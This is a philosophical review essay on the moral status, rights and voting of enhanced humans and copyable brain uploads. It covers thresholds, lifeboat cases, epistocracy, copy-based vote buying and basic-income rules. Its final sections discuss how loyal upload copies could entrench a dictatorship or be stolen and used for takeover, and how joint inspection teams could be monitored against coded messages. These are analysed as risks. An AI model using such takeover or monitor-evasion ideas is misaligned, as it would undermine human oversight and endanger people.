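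Agar's moral argument assumes that post-persons would always treat ordinary people as they deserve. He thinks this would still be bad for ordinary people, because humans sacrifice animals for benefits as well as in emergencies. Humans give monkeys diseases to test drugs, and would be outraged if a doctor then put a monkey ahead of a human on the waiting list for the treatment. Post-persons might be entitled to experiment on ordinary people in the same way. Agar concludes that, since nobody has a duty to create post-persons, people should avoid creating beings whose needs would take precedence over their own.

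Whether persons would keep their present rights once post-persons existed depends on why nobody may now experiment on a person against her will. One explanation is that she can reason and answer for her actions, which would still be true. Agar prefers the explanation that no one involved has a higher status than hers, which would stop being true. In support, he points out that people are allowed to feed carrots to rabbits and use monkeys in medical research. Those cases show that carrots and monkeys lack the protection persons have, but not that persons would lose it if beings of higher status existed.

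Michael Hauskeller thinks talk of moral status is mostly shorthand for differences in capacities that people find morally relevant. A rock has no status because it can't feel or think, so nothing anyone does can hurt it. On this account, a claim that enhanced people have higher status adds nothing until someone identifies a difference in capacity and explains why it matters. He argues that there isn't enough reason to expect radical enhancement to produce such a difference. He also denies that it would be wrong to create post-persons even if they did have higher status.

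Ingmar Persson defends this second denial in an exchange described in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021). He argues that nobody could morally object if post-persons sacrificed people only when morality allowed it. Agar replies that justice gives priority to whoever is worst off, which in a mixed society would be ordinary people. This is a reason to care how ordinary people would fare, but it is hard to reconcile with Agar's claim that post-persons' needs would rightly come before theirs.

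### Douglas's reply

Thomas Douglas, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts more of the objection than Buchanan does. He argues that Buchanan's defence fails because a weak threshold explains the equality of existing people just as well as a strong one. Ordinary people might also lose some of their moral protection against being sacrificed, even if they kept all their present abilities, because that protection could depend partly on who else exists and how much they matter. An employee's seniority similarly falls when her firm hires someone above her.

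His alternative is to look at how immunity from permissible harm is distributed across everyone. Suppose there are 100 people, each of whom may be killed only to save 1,000 others, and enhancement turns 50 of them into post-persons. Using figures like McMahan's, killing a post-person would then require saving 2,000 ordinary people, while killing one of the other 50 would require saving only 900 post-persons. As a rough measure, average immunity rises from 1,000 to 1,450. The unenhanced 50 lose some immunity, but the overall distribution need not be worse.

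Whether it is worse depends on how much weight equality and the worst-off deserve. An egalitarian could object to the new gap, and someone who gives strong priority to the worst-off could object to the fall from 1,000 to 900. Neither objection would apply if everyone had the enhancement. Terrill suggests strengthening the protections of beings that currently have lower status, namely animals, so that those protections would be worth having if ordinary people ever needed them.

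Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, makes three further points against Agar:

- Monkeys are a poor guide to how ordinary people would fare, because humans often mistreat monkeys, while Agar assumes that post-persons never mistreat anyone. If morality requires people to compensate animals for the harm they do them, animals might be no worse off in a world of perfectly moral humans than in a world without humans.
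- Even uncompensated harm could be outweighed. Suppose a god-like observer is deciding whether to add persons to a world that contains only animals. The animals would be worse off, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives, so it isn't clear that adding them would be wrong.
- If existing people became post-persons, they would benefit by becoming harder to sacrifice, provided that they remained the same individuals.

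Fabiano (2024), in *Persons vs. supra-persons and the undermining of individual interests*, questions the third benefit. A man called John might have so little in common with the supra-person he became that John would gain little from the change. The supra-person's fulfilling life also gives John no reason to accept the change, because people don't normally weigh the interests of individuals who do not exist. Fabiano argues more broadly that existing people have reasons to avoid a change that would make their own lives worse, even if it made the world better.

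The case of the god-like observer has a similar weakness. An observer outside the world has nothing to lose, but a parliament deciding whether to license the enhancement would be deciding on behalf of people who could lose something.

### Saving one post-person or five ordinary people

Suppose a lifeboat can reach either a post-person called Vera or five ordinary people, and everyone left behind will drown. Each of the five would live another 40 years if rescued, for a total of 200. Assume for simplicity that a year is worth the same to each of them.

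The answer depends on whether status multiplies a loss. Shelly Kagan thinks it does. On his view, as Lloyd explains it, an injury to a human is morally worse than an equally severe injury to a dog. Status rises with a being's psychological capacities, so there is no reason for it to stop at the human level. A simple version of the view compares outcomes by adding up

moral weight = status × well-being lost

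Kagan expects practical rules to use a few broad levels of status, since nobody could measure each individual's status exactly. People could then treat all ordinary adults as equals, but this equality would only be a useful approximation, and an enhanced person far outside the human range could need a separate level. Lloyd argues that people's intuitions support Kagan's view less than they first appear to.

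The table shows whom the boat should save if Vera has 40, 120 or 300 years left.

| View | 40 years | 120 years | 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, and each life counts once | The five | The five | The five |
| Equal status, but the larger total loss counts more | The five | The five | Vera |
| Graded status, with Vera's set at twice theirs | The five | Vera | Vera |
| Second threshold, with Vera as far above people as people are above sheep | Vera | Vera | Vera |

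Buchanan's view fits the first row, although equal status doesn't by itself require a rescuer to save the larger number. The second row is a simple version of DeGrazia's interests model. Under it, the rescuer saves Vera when she has 300 years left, because she would lose more than the other five together. One of Douglas's criticisms of the interests model is that ordinary people could do badly under it even though it gives everyone equal status. He adds that people's wish not to be outranked is no evidence about what status they have.

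McMahan's figures, which already allow for Vera's longer life, favour her much less than the last row does. If one supra-person is worth at most two ordinary people, the five should live. But his figures concern killing, and people may apply different rules to rescue. Agar expects a wider gap between supra-persons and ordinary people, because the gaps between rocks, sheep and persons are all large. On his view, the boat might well have to go to Vera.

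A gap that wide could also affect whom people may kill. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* observes that most people would divert a runaway trolley from one human towards five sheep. By the same reasoning, someone could divert it from Vera towards five ordinary people. The other views would send her the lifeboat, but that alone does not commit them to this conclusion, since killing someone is usually much harder to justify than leaving them unrescued.

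The same chapter considers a rescuer who doesn't know whether a post-human has higher status than an ordinary person. If the rescuer can save only one of the two, it recommends saving the post-human, because that can't be wrong if they have equal status and may be required if they don't. This argument overlooks fairness, because if the two are equal, always saving the post-human denies ordinary people the chance of rescue that a coin toss would give them.

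The argument also fails when the choice is between Vera and five other people, since saving Vera would be a serious mistake if she had no higher status. A rescuer who thinks that Vera counts as either one person or 20 should save her only if the rescuer believes the chance that she counts as 20 is more than about 21 per cent. At that chance, her expected value is 1 + 19 × 0.21, or about five people.

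### People with severe cognitive disabilities

Some people have disabilities so severe that they will never plan for the future or understand a reason. A theory that ranks post-persons above ordinary people because of their mental abilities may also rank ordinary people above people with such disabilities.

McMahan points out that almost nobody thinks it could be permissible to kill a severely disabled human for organs, even to save several lives, yet most people would accept killing a chimpanzee with equal or greater mental abilities. He knows of no satisfactory explanation for the difference, and concludes that anyone who defends the rights of such humans should at least stop eating meat. He adds that if Vera matters more than an ordinary adult, this strongly suggests that status depends on psychological capacity.

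Buchanan's threshold gives full protection to the great majority of people with intellectual disabilities, who can give and respond to reasons. Someone who can't do this at all would fall below it, unless another argument applied. Kagan also counts what a being could easily have been, which would raise her status somewhat but still leave her below a typical human. Lloyd argues that the most natural justification for this adjustment faces serious difficulties.

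Under the interests model, a disabled person's suffering matters no less than anyone else's, but she might get lower priority for a lifeboat if she had less to lose by dying. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* reports Peter Singer's similar view that some animals have greater capacities for enjoyment and suffering than some severely impaired humans, and that in such cases the animals' interests should come first.

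Basing rights on membership of the human species would protect every human equally. Bernard Williams thought that "it's a human being" is a good enough reason to favour someone. But if gene editing gave a chimpanzee the mind of a ten-year-old child, few people would deny it a child's protection because of its species. This rule could also harm ordinary humans, because post-persons might become a separate species and favour one another for the same reason.

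A relationship can strengthen a disabled person's claims without anyone having to rank people's minds. Parents have special duties to a severely disabled daughter, and a society may have duties to everyone born into it. Such duties could also protect ordinary people if post-persons grew up as their children and neighbours, but they would offer little protection against post-persons who arrived from elsewhere.

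### Restricting the liberty of ordinary adults

People with equal status need not have equal liberty. A court can appoint a guardian to manage the money of someone with severe dementia without implying that her life matters less. In a 2009 essay, "Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement", the bioethicist Daniel Wikler asked why a cognitively enhanced majority could not similarly restrict ordinary adults for their own good, since the gap in ability might be just as large.

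One answer is that competence has a fixed threshold, so adults who understand a decision well enough may make it themselves, however much better someone else understands it. A patient can refuse an operation even though the surgeon knows far more about it. England's Mental Capacity Act takes this approach. Under the Act, people have capacity to make a decision if they can understand the relevant information, remember it, weigh it and communicate their decision, and making an unwise decision doesn't prove that they lack capacity.

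If competence were judged by comparison with other people, an ordinary adult would count as incompetent once enough of her neighbours had the enhancement. This is hard to defend, because she would manage her money as well as before.

A fixed threshold may still not protect ordinary people, however, because the ability a task requires depends on how the task is designed. Suppose that 95 per cent of ordinary adults understand the five options on a pension form. An enhanced majority then replaces the form with a contract of 400 interacting clauses, which enhanced people can read in a minute but only 10 per cent of ordinary adults understand. The threshold for managing a pension is still "understands the choice well enough", but meeting it now takes far more intelligence. A woman who ran her own affairs at 40 might therefore need a guardian at 50 without having lost any ability.

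Ordinary people already design banks, leases and tax forms that most of them can use but that some people with mild intellectual disabilities can't use without help. If it is fair to restrict those people's rights instead of making these things simpler, an enhanced majority could use the same argument to restrict the rights of ordinary people.

Suppose the new, more complex contract earns each of 90 million enhanced people an extra $200 a year and costs each of 10 million ordinary people $3,000 a year in mistakes. The gain is $18 billion and the loss $30 billion, so the old contract is better overall. If only a million ordinary people remained, and the other 99 million were enhanced, the gain would be $19.8 billion and the loss $3 billion. The majority would then have a good reason to adopt the new contract, but not to place the remaining million under guardianship. It could keep the simple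 contract for anyone who wanted it, or use part of the gain to pay for advisers for ordinary people.

The United Nations convention on the rights of people with disabilities takes a similar approach. It recognises that they have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires governments to provide the support they need to use it. A guardian would be easier to justify if support had failed, and then only for the decisions the person could not make.

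Support from post-persons might fail if their reasons were as hard to express as Agar thinks. An adviser could then tell an ordinary client what to do but not why. The client could still ask for a second opinion and check how earlier advice had turned out, much as patients do with drugs whose chemistry they don't understand. She would be relying on trust that she was free to withdraw.

Restrictions that protect other people are harder to resist. If enhanced drivers almost never had accidents, a government might ban everyone else from driving, just as it now bans people with very poor eyesight. Fixing the level of competence people need to run their own lives would not prevent this, because the acceptable level of danger to others can fall as safer drivers become available. Ordinary people would still have a claim to affordable transport, but perhaps not to drive themselves.

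### Rule by the more competent

Enhanced people might claim a right to govern because votes affect others as well as the voter. Plato wanted philosophers to rule, and John Stuart Mill proposed in 1861 that better-educated citizens should have extra votes. Rule by the more knowledgeable is now called epistocracy. Its best-known recent defender, the philosopher Jason Brennan, argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that ignorant voters wrong the people who must live under their choices, just as a jury wrongs a defendant if it convicts without considering the evidence.

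The gap between enhanced and ordinary voters could make this argument much stronger. But even if politics had right answers, one enhanced voter would not always decide better than many ordinary ones. Suppose an ordinary voter picks the better of two policies 60 per cent of the time and an enhanced voter 95 per cent. If 101 ordinary voters make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, which works because individual mistakes tend to cancel out.

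The theorem works in reverse if ordinary voters are worse than chance. If each is right 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 16 per cent of the time. Real voters also make many of the same mistakes because they share sources of information, and copies of one upload would have even more mistakes in common. Democrats and epistocrats therefore disagree partly about how often ordinary voters are wrong together.

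If voters are independent and better than chance, excluding the weaker ones wastes information. The most accurate rule weights each vote by

log (p / (1 − p))

where p is the voter's chance of being right. On the figures above, an enhanced vote would count for about seven ordinary ones. This supports Mill's extra votes more than it supports disenfranchising anyone.

The philosopher David Estlund objects that knowing better doesn't give someone a right to rule. A doctor may know what her neighbour should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to decide his meals. Power over people needs a justification that they could reasonably accept, and reasonable people will disagree about who is wise enough to govern them. Brennan can answer that democracy also imposes decisions on people who reject them, so it needs a justification too. This is a strong reply, but equal votes give the losing side the same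 share of power as everyone else.

Estlund also warns that a selected electorate may have biases that outweigh its greater knowledge. This is a serious risk if enhancement is expensive, because most enhanced voters would then come from rich families. They might predict the effects of different taxes very well and still prefer the tax that benefited them. DeGrazia's post-persons would be impartial, but taking a drug that improved memory or being selected by a genetic score for IQ would not make anyone impartial.

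Brennan has suggested a way to reduce this bias. A government could ask all citizens what they want, test their knowledge and record their income, sex and race. Statisticians would then estimate what the public would choose if it kept the same social make-up but was fully informed. This would prevent rich voters from dominating just because more of them passed the test. The method could not estimate what ordinary people would want if they had enhanced minds, because the data would include no such people. Whoever wrote the test would also have great power over the result.

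Self-interest has distorted such judgements before. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* recounts that Aristotle defended slavery by claiming that some people lacked the capacity for deliberation and foresight and needed masters who had it. Apologists for slavery in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries made similar claims using quasi-scientific theories of race. Unlike those slaveholders, enhanced people might really be more able, but they would still stand to gain from the judgement. If they were wrong, people without votes would have no peaceful way to remove them from power.

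### Which arguments for equality survive

Arguments for equal status that depend on people having roughly equal abilities would fail if enhancements were large. Thomas Hobbes thought people were naturally equal partly because the weakest could kill the strongest, by a trick or with help. But ordinary people could not easily kill an upload with backups in several countries. They also could not rely on being needed as workers or trading partners if enhanced people could do everything more cheaply themselves.

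Buchanan's argument still holds, because an adult who can understand reasons and answer for her actions keeps that ability when someone far cleverer is born. Having that ability is a good ground for saying that nobody may experiment on her or kill her for another's benefit, and neither McMahan nor Agar has identified an ability that would clearly override it. The argument does not cover people who can't respond to reasons, so they need protection based on their ability to suffer and their relationships with others.

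Even if enhanced people have the same status as everyone else, they may have stronger claims to some scarce benefits. Someone who will live for 300 more years may have a stronger claim to a place in a lifeboat, for the same reason that a doctor may put a younger patient first. A society that wanted to limit this advantage could distribute some things, such as emergency care, by lottery or by the number of lives saved.

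The case for equal liberty still holds where ordinary people can manage their own lives, though the majority may have to keep some institutions simple. Everyone has interests at stake, and no group can be trusted to certify its own superiority. Those reasons are enough to justify equal votes, even if some voters are wiser than others. Thomas Jefferson, although he enslaved hundreds of people, argued in an 1809 letter that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him the master of anyone else's person or property.

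## Sharing income and votes with people who can be copied

Equal votes are fair only if nobody can create new voters at will. Raising a voter now takes about 18 years, and parents can't count on the child to agree with them. A rich upload could copy itself into a million adult voters in an afternoon, and they would all start out with its opinions. Rules that give everyone an equal share of public money have the same weakness.

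Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Strange Intelligence*, argues that individual rights require stable persons whom a state can count. He tests this with "fission-fusion monsters", beings that divide and merge at will. In his 2015 blog post *How Robots and Monsters Might Break*, one such monster splits into a million individuals, claims a vote and a welfare-office cookie for each, and then merges back into one. Counting could also fail if two minds shared some of their parts. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, argue that the number of conscious subjects need not be a definite whole number.

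### Getting more from the same money

Shulman and Bostrom use "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources. They use it instead of "utility monster", the philosopher Robert Nozick's name for a creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to it.

Ordinary uploads could become super-beneficiaries because they are cheap to run. In the earlier bookkeeping example, an upload costs $2,000 a year and a human needs $15,000, so the money that keeps one human alive for a year could run seven uploads.

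A single upload can benefit from much larger sums than a human can, because it can pay to run faster. The cost of running an upload rises roughly in line with its speed, so an upload with $2 million could run a thousand times faster than a human and experience about a thousand years in one calendar year.

Shulman and Bostrom include copying as one way uploads could gain stronger claims than humans as a group, because uploads could soon outnumber humans. Their other routes mostly require specially designed minds. They suggest that evolution made pain more intense than pleasure because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. A designer could remove this imbalance, or build a mind whose main wish is already satisfied, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. These routes are less relevant to a faithful upload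 of an accountant, who would have the same pleasures and wishes as the original. Editing the upload heavily enough to change them might produce a different person.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post written for the research group Arb, points out that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence that digital minds will be cheaper than humans to keep alive. The first uploads may well not be cheaper. An upload that needed as much hardware as the largest brain simulation so far, and ran as slowly, would cost far more than a human to keep alive and would experience far less in the same period.

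### One strong claim and many ordinary ones

The same post objects that Shulman and Bostrom confuse two kinds of claim. A million uploads may need more in total than one human, but this doesn't make any of them a super-beneficiary.

Suppose a charity has $15,000 left. It could feed Rosa for a year, run seven uploads for a year at human speed, or run one upload, Tomas, for a year at seven times human speed, so that he experiences seven years. Someone who adds up years of life would rank the last two options equally, and both above feeding Rosa. But many people think claims should be compared one person at a time. On that view, Tomas might have a stronger claim than Rosa, because he has seven years at stake and she has one. None of the seven uploads has a stronger claim than hers, since each would also gain one year.

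The charity might still choose the seven, as a lifeboat crew might save seven people instead of one. Or it could draw lots, which would give Rosa one chance in eight. Even Tomas's claim is weaker than it first appears, because at human speed he could survive the year on $2,000, whereas Rosa will starve without the money.

### The value of identical lives

If the seven uploads were copies living the same life, their claims together might count for no more than one. The physicist Adrian Kent examines this possibility in *Replication Ethics* (2019). In his thought experiment, Alice, Bob and many others are 21 and terminally ill, and there is just time to scan their brains. An isolated computer can then run N lives. It could run N different people once each, or run Alice N times with identical surroundings and inputs, so that every run contains the same experiences. None of the Alices would know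 about the others.

If each life has a value V, both options are worth N × V. Running Alice N times would also be cheaper, since it needs only one scan. So a government that wanted to create as many good lives as possible might run her a billion times and let Bob die.

Kent considers two ways to resist this conclusion. The first, "replication futility", is the view that repeating Alice's life adds nothing. One reason to believe it is that all the runs might amount to a single set of experiences if experience depends only on how information is processed. The weaker view, "replication inferiority", is that N runs of Alice are worth less than N different lives. Kent finds a universe of a billion identical Alices less interesting and less good than one with a billion different people. It also seems unjust to give Alice N lives when N people could have had one each.

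If a glitch briefly made one pixel in Alice's visual field a slightly different shade, her life would have almost the same value. So if an identical second run of her life is worthless, a nearly identical one must be nearly worthless too.

The philosopher William MacAskill, working with Christian Tarsney, offers a less drastic answer called the saturation view. Forethought's *The Saturation View* argues that, on many theories of population ethics, the best possible future would consist almost entirely of copies of a few beings. *The Reified Referent* explains that, under the saturation view, near duplicates add less and less value as their number grows, so a world of varied, excellent lives is better than an equally happy world of clones. But MacAskill, replying to comments on *The Saturation View*, says that a second identical life adds almost as much value as the first.

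These arguments are mainly about which lives to create, and they are a poor reason to give less to copies who already exist. If two copies of Alice are about to lose power and only one is saved, the other dies. Bostrom and Shulman think that two runs of a program contain twice as much experience as one, so they would say that torturing both copies is twice as bad as torturing one. In practice, working copies would also soon live different lives, because they would meet different clients.

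Kent recognises the danger that, if similarity reduces a life's value, someone might decide that a suburb of lawyers with similar careers is worth less than the same number of people chosen at random. He suggests that any sensible measure of similarity might treat all existing humans as too different for their lives to be discounted. Two copies who have spent twenty years with different families and jobs should probably be exempt for the same reason.

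### An equal basic income

If uploads drive wages below what a human can live on, a government could tax the growing economy and pay everyone a basic income. Suppose a country has ten million humans and $200 billion a year for these payments. Each human gets $20,000, which is $5,000 more than they need to live. The table shows what happens as people make copies and the budget stays the same.

| Copies | People in total | Equal payment | Result |
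|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | $20,000 | Everyone can live on it |
| 3.3 million | 13.3 million | $15,000 | Humans can only just survive |
| 10 million | 20 million | $10,000 | Humans go hungry |
| 90 million | 100 million | $2,000 | Uploads can only just keep running |

While the payment is above $2,000, it covers the cost of running another copy even if the copy never finds work. People could therefore keep making copies until the payment fell to $2,000. Higher taxes would not solve the problem. With a budget of $400 billion, copying could continue until there were 200 million people, and each would still get $2,000.

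The Arb post replies that equal treatment does not require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits to people with greater needs, and few citizens consider this unfair to everyone else. By the same reasoning, the government could pay each human $15,000 and each upload $2,000. Payments to humans would total $150 billion, and the other $50 billion would support 25 million uploads.

This is a good answer until the 25 million places are full. After that, the government has to refuse somebody, and cutting off one human would free enough money for seven uploads. Shulman and Bostrom note that societies already protect minorities who are expensive to support, such as elderly people, white rhinos and the British royal family. Governments also spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. But an upload who works at the local hospital belongs to the community as much as her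 human neighbours do, and the principles of non-discrimination rule out treating her as less important because she runs on a computer.

Another possibility is to give each original one payment and make the copies share it. This would protect the budget, but any member of the group could impoverish the others by making more copies. Someone who received $20,000 could make nine copies, and all ten would have just enough to keep running. A tenth copy would leave everyone with less than they need to run, including copies who had no say in the decision.

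Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a universal safety net would soon require rules on digital reproduction. The simplest rule would require whoever creates a copy to support it, as parents must support a child. Public money would then support copies whose makers had gone bankrupt or broken the law.

### Giving humans 100, 0 or 0.01 per cent

Shulman and Bostrom also compare giving humans all of the world's resources, none of them or 0.01 per cent, with super-beneficiaries getting the rest. Someone who wanted the greatest total well-being would find giving humans 0.01 per cent about 99.99 per cent as good as giving them nothing. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might find it at least 90 per cent as good as having everything, because digital minds would make the economy astronomically larger.

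They don't explain the 90 per cent figure. The Arb post's guess is that they are relying on diminishing returns, meaning that extra money does less for people who are already rich. Whether that justifies the figure depends on how fast the returns diminish.

Suppose that every tenfold rise in income adds one point of well-being, starting from zero at bare subsistence, and that the average person now lives at ten times subsistence. If the economy grew a millionfold and the human population stayed the same, humans would have 7 points each if they held all the resources. With 0.01 per cent of the resources, they would have 3 points each, or 43 per cent as many. The smaller share would give them 90 per cent as many points as the whole only if the economy grew by a factor of 10³⁹.

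Well-being would therefore have to level off much more sharply. This is possible, because people with perfect health, very long lives and beautiful homes might have little left to buy. But the Arb post notes that Bostrom has elsewhere suggested new technology might give humans expensive ways to reach much higher well-being.

The compromise is attractive even if the 90 per cent figure is wrong. In the example, humans would starve if they had nothing, but 0.01 per cent of the resources would make them a hundred times richer than they are now. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that present-day humanity might control a larger share, such as 10 per cent. That would give humans 6 of the 7 points and still leave the super-beneficiaries 90 per cent of the resources.

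Shulman and Bostrom think the harder problem is making such an agreement last once digital minds vastly outnumber humans. If every copy had a vote, the new majority could cancel the agreement.

### Ten million voters and six million copies

Suppose an electorate of ten million is evenly split on a proposal to abolish inheritance tax. A rich upload called Oskar supports abolition. Just before voter registration closes, he makes six million copies of himself. At $2,000 a year each, running them for a month costs him $1 billion. If every copy votes as he does, abolition wins by 11 million to 5 million. His side would also have the two-thirds majority that many countries require to change their constitutions.

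| Rule | Result | Who has the strongest complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy gets a vote | 11 million to 5 million | Voters who oppose abolition |
| Oskar and his copies share one vote | A tie | The copies |
| Copies wait seven years to vote | A tie now, but possibly 11 million to 5 million later | The copies at first, and opponents of abolition later |
| Oskar must pay a bond for each copy | 11 million to 5 million if he can afford it | Voters who can't afford copies |
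| Oskar may make only one copy | 5,000,001 to 5 million | People who want more copies |

#### One vote each

Giving every copy a vote treats Oskar's copies as full citizens. They have a good case for this, because they will have to obey the country's laws, including any on erasure or minimum wages. In *New in Draft*, an excerpt from his 2026 paper, Schwitzgebel says a similar copy is not fully equal to her original if she is stateless and cannot vote.

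The people who oppose abolition also have a good case. They still have one vote each, but Oskar has in effect bought six million. An opponent's only defence would be to make copies too, so elections would go to whichever side could pay for more computers. Poor voters would lose influence even if they kept their votes.

Doubt about whether uploads are conscious makes a mistake in either direction more serious. Schwitzgebel (2023) argues in *The Full Rights Dilemma* that treating doubtful cases as persons risks sacrificing human interests for beings without interests worth the sacrifice, while refusing risks terribly wronging beings who are persons. In this case, the government might let software that feels nothing outvote five million people, or deny six million people any say in whether they live.

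#### One vote shared among the copies

The essay *3. Uploading* proposes counting only the original biological person, so that if that person's upload makes copies, they all share one vote, one set of human rights and one unit of moral worth. Shulman and Bostrom also mention vote sharing as one way to stop people from winning elections by copying themselves. Counting original people spares officials from deciding how many people a group of overlapping minds contains.

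Votes and money can be divided among copies, but each copy needs a full right not to be tortured, because a fraction of that right would not help a copy in pain. The proposal also gives the copies almost no political protection, because all six million would have only one vote between them, even if parliament wanted to erase them.

The unfairness grows as copies lead separate lives. Suppose Ines made one copy twenty years ago. The copy took the name Clara, moved to the coast, became a teacher and had a daughter. Ines is still a lawyer in the capital. Each has half a vote, and since they now disagree about most things, their half-votes usually cancel out.

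If Ines then makes two more copies and all four women share equally, Clara's half falls to a quarter. The law could instead make Ines share only her own half with the new copies. Clara would then keep her half, but she could never have a full vote, because of a decision made before she had a separate life. Identical twins begin as one embryo, and nobody thinks they should share a vote.

Schwitzgebel asks about two copies who separated twenty years ago but stayed almost exactly alike. He suggests that the years they have lived and their relationships with different people might matter regardless of any difference in personality. Time spent apart is a better test of whether each copy should have a vote than how much they differ. Testing for difference would require officials to examine people's minds and opinions, and two people who agree about everything still both have to live under the law.

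#### A waiting period

Schwitzgebel considers making copies wait before they can vote. He thinks 18 years would be excessive for mature adults and suggests seven, which he describes as a typical wait for immigrants applying for citizenship. A waiting period would stop Oskar from winning the present vote, and would stop a group from splitting just before an election and merging just after it.

But the delay might cost a patient buyer nothing. If the copies earned enough to pay for their own computers, Oskar could keep all six million running for seven years and win the next vote on the tax. The copies might come to disagree with him during those years, which is a benefit of waiting, because separate experience makes it more likely that the votes belong to six million people with their own opinions.

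The law would have to count calendar years, because if it counted experienced time, copies running at a thousand times human speed would qualify in about two and a half days. But under that rule, these copies would live through 7,000 years without a vote. Schwitzgebel also asks whether copies running at a tenth of human speed should get a tenth of a vote. If votes depended on speed, people could buy more votes by renting faster computers, so it is safer to give everyone an equal vote, whatever their speed.

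#### Bonds and limits

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone creating a mind could be required to post a bond first, large enough to meet its needs. If computing prices kept halving every two years, about $7,000 would pay to run a copy at human speed indefinitely. Six million bonds would cost Oskar $42 billion. The requirement would protect the welfare budget, but it would protect the election only if nobody on either side could afford the bonds.

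Limiting the number of copies protects the election better. Schwitzgebel considers letting each person divide once a year. Oskar, starting alone, would then need 23 years to make six million copies. But if every upload did the same, their population would double each year and grow about a thousandfold in a decade. A lasting limit would therefore have to make copies share their original's allowance or cap the total number of new copies each year. Schwitzgebel also mentions designing digital people to reproduce at a human pace and cost, though he says they might find this needlessly restrictive.

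Limits on copying have a moral advantage over sharing votes, because they don't take a vote from anyone who already exists. They also make it easier to treat each copy fairly. A country that allowed few copies could let a new copy and its original share one vote at first, with each person's share rising to a full vote over seven years. Oskar would gain almost nothing, and Ines and Clara would each have had a full vote for 13 years.

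A temporary difference in treatment like this need not imply that copies are inferior. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that an artificial person could be a full person and still be owed different things from a human. They reject simply extending human rights to artificial persons, partly because identity and survival would work differently for them. They write about artificial intelligence, but the argument also applies to uploads who can divide. It would not justify giving Clara half a vote for life, since after twenty years her life is no more entangled with her original's than one twin's is with the other's.

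### Copies who would die for a shared goal

Voting rules protect people only if soldiers and police enforce them. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that some groups of copies might not fear punishment. He calls a group of related uploads a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for its aims.

He expects such groups to form because they would be productive. Members of a superorganism would accept being erased at the end of a task, which a short-lived copy that wanted to go on living would resist. In a market where workers earn barely enough to cover the cost of running them, even a small advantage in productivity could let these groups displace everyone else.

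Some people may already be willing to die if copies of them live on. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. He adds that a soldier who would die once for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times, as long as other copies carried on her projects. A recruiter would need to find only one such soldier, because she could be copied.

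Shulman imagines two countries with weapons of mass destruction to show how this could weaken deterrence. Either could destroy the other in a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would see a 90 per cent chance of dying as a disaster, but a superorganism might see the loss of 90 per cent of its members as temporary, because it could take over the defeated country's resources, build new computers and restart the missing copies.

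Criminal law would also have this problem, since the threat of prison or death would do little to deter a copy that expects to be erased by evening. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that courts might have to direct penalties at the goals of the copy's group or at whoever created the group. Such penalties could also work as a deterrent. A group that wants to build cities on Mars may not care about losing a million members, but it would care about losing the computers and factories it needs to build them.

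#### Ruling without public support

A dictator depends on soldiers, police and officials who might refuse an order. The attempted coup of 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. A ruler with the file of one loyal uploaded officer could avoid this risk by filling the army, police and civil service with copies of her.

Shulman explains how a ruler could keep copied officers from becoming less loyal with experience. Investigators would test many copies in staged situations and inspect their software. After a short period of work, a fresh copy from the same file would replace each officer before her opinions could change. With enough computers, the ruler could assign one such copy to watch each of the other residents. Bostrom and Shulman warn that better ways of coordinating people could make despots harder to overthrow and reduce their need to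 satisfy the public or the elite.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson says organisations might become somewhat larger, but he doubts that superorganisms would take over the economy or a whole civilisation. He argues that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains from coordination without requiring workers to share all their values. Copies also have to adapt to different jobs, and it may be impossible to merge what they learn into one mind. The copy that is best on average could be much worse at each job than a specialist.

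This is a strong objection to Shulman's economic forecast, but it is less reassuring about a dictatorship. A ruler might accept a less inventive police force in return for perfect loyalty, and an army doesn't have to win customers. The ruler might eventually lose out to more innovative countries, but the country's residents could wait a very long time for that.

#### Stolen computers

Someone who wants such an army might steal the processing power to run it instead of paying for it. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the danger from uploads depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can protect their processing power from theft, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if thieves can easily take it.

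Bostrom and Shulman describe why theft would be so tempting. A hacker who replaces a population of uploads could kill millions of people and get richer by doing it, because the attack can leave every computer intact and the hacker's own copies can start working on them immediately. An invader who massacres a human population destroys the workforce that made the country productive.

Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. This advantage shrinks each year as computers improve and uploads don't arrive. They are less confident that scanning brains before scientists fully understand them would help. Doing so would increase the number of uploads at the start. They also tentatively favour open research and free software, but warn that openness could make things worse if computers can't be made secure.

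#### Joint control

Loyal copies could also protect people from a dictator. Shulman points out that a police force of uniformly loyal copies could enforce a liberal constitution as reliably as it could enforce a tyranny. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that countries create autonomous AI armies and security forces only under the joint control of several groups in society, with active measures to prevent coups. The case for doing the same with armies of uploads is at least as strong.

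Shulman describes how rival countries could check on each other by supplying copies to joint inspection teams. The teams would run inside an open-source program that protected them from tampering, and every member could see the same information and raise an alarm independently. Messages to the outside would be short and public, so that nobody could hide coded messages in them. Regularly returning the inspectors to earlier saved states would stop them from passing on military secrets.

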